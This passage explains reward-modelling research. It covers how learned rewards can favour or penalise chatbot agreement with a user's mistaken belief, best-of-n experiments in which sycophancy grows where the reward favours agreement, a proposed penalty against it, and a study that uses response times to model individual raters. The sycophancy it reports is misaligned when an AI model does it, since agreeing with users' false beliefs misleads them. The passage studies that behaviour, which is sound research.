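A learned reward can favor corrections even when raters usually prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that when the preference model fits, which one the reward favors depends on the average log odds that raters prefer agreement, taken over pairs that contain one agreeing answer and one correction. For example, 90% of corrections might be dull, with raters preferring agreement to them 60% of the time. The other 10% might be so good that raters prefer them to agreement 99% of the time. The average is then 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 ×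 4.60, or about −0.09, so corrections get the higher average score even though raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Average scores predict the effect of light training, but under heavy training a few answers with extremely high scores can matter more.

The researchers tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a tentative wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

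They then had a chatbot generate several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the chatbot generated more answers to choose from, it became more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the rest. This supports the account of how training amplifies a bias in the reward. It is weaker evidence that the bias came from raters, because the experiment measured reward models, not the people whose choices trained them.

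They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example, that penalty is 0.41, which would keep the chatbot's agreement at 30%. The designers need a reliable way to detect when an answer agrees with a false belief, and they have to decide that raters' liking for agreement shouldn't count. The method also doesn't remove any sycophancy the chatbot had before this training.

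### Raters who want different things

A single reward model also hides differences between raters. One alternative is to train a network on many people's comparisons so that it can infer a new person's values from a few examples, without further training. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that a simple network of this kind can remain wrong about some people no matter how many of their comparisons it is given.

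The network summarises a person by averaging the differences between the options she picked and those she rejected, then applies a fixed linear formula, which understates strong preferences relative to weak ones. Suppose a rater gives a weight of 1 to an answer's brevity and 4 to its accuracy, and each pair of answers differs by one unit in one of these but not both. With β = 1, she picks the briefer answer 73% of the time and the more accurate one 98% of the time. She therefore picks the briefer answer 46 percentage points more often than she rejects it, and the more accurate one 96 points more often. A linear formula that correctly turns 46 points into a weight of 1 will turn 96 points into a weight of only 2.1, rather than 4.

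The network still gives accuracy more weight than brevity, but not enough more. If one answer is a unit more accurate than another but three units less brief, the rater prefers it by 4 − 3 = 1. The network would score it lower than the other answer, because 2.1 − 3 is negative.

Sun and colleagues say it is fundamentally impossible to adapt to unseen people from comparisons alone, but their proof covers only networks with this fixed formula. Ordinary logistic regression would recover the rater's weights from the same kind of comparisons, given enough of them. The Bradley–Terry model of the rater is correct throughout, and the error comes from a learner that is too simple.

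Their solution is to also record how long people take to answer. In many psychological models of decision-making, people choose faster when their preference is stronger, so response times can reveal differences in strength that look smaller when expressed as 73% and 98%. Sun and colleagues report that adding response times made predictions for unfamiliar people substantially more robust, both in simulations and on data from real decisions. But this adds the assumption that a slower answer means a weaker preference, so a rater who stopped to answer the phone halfway through a comparison would look almost indifferent between the two answers.
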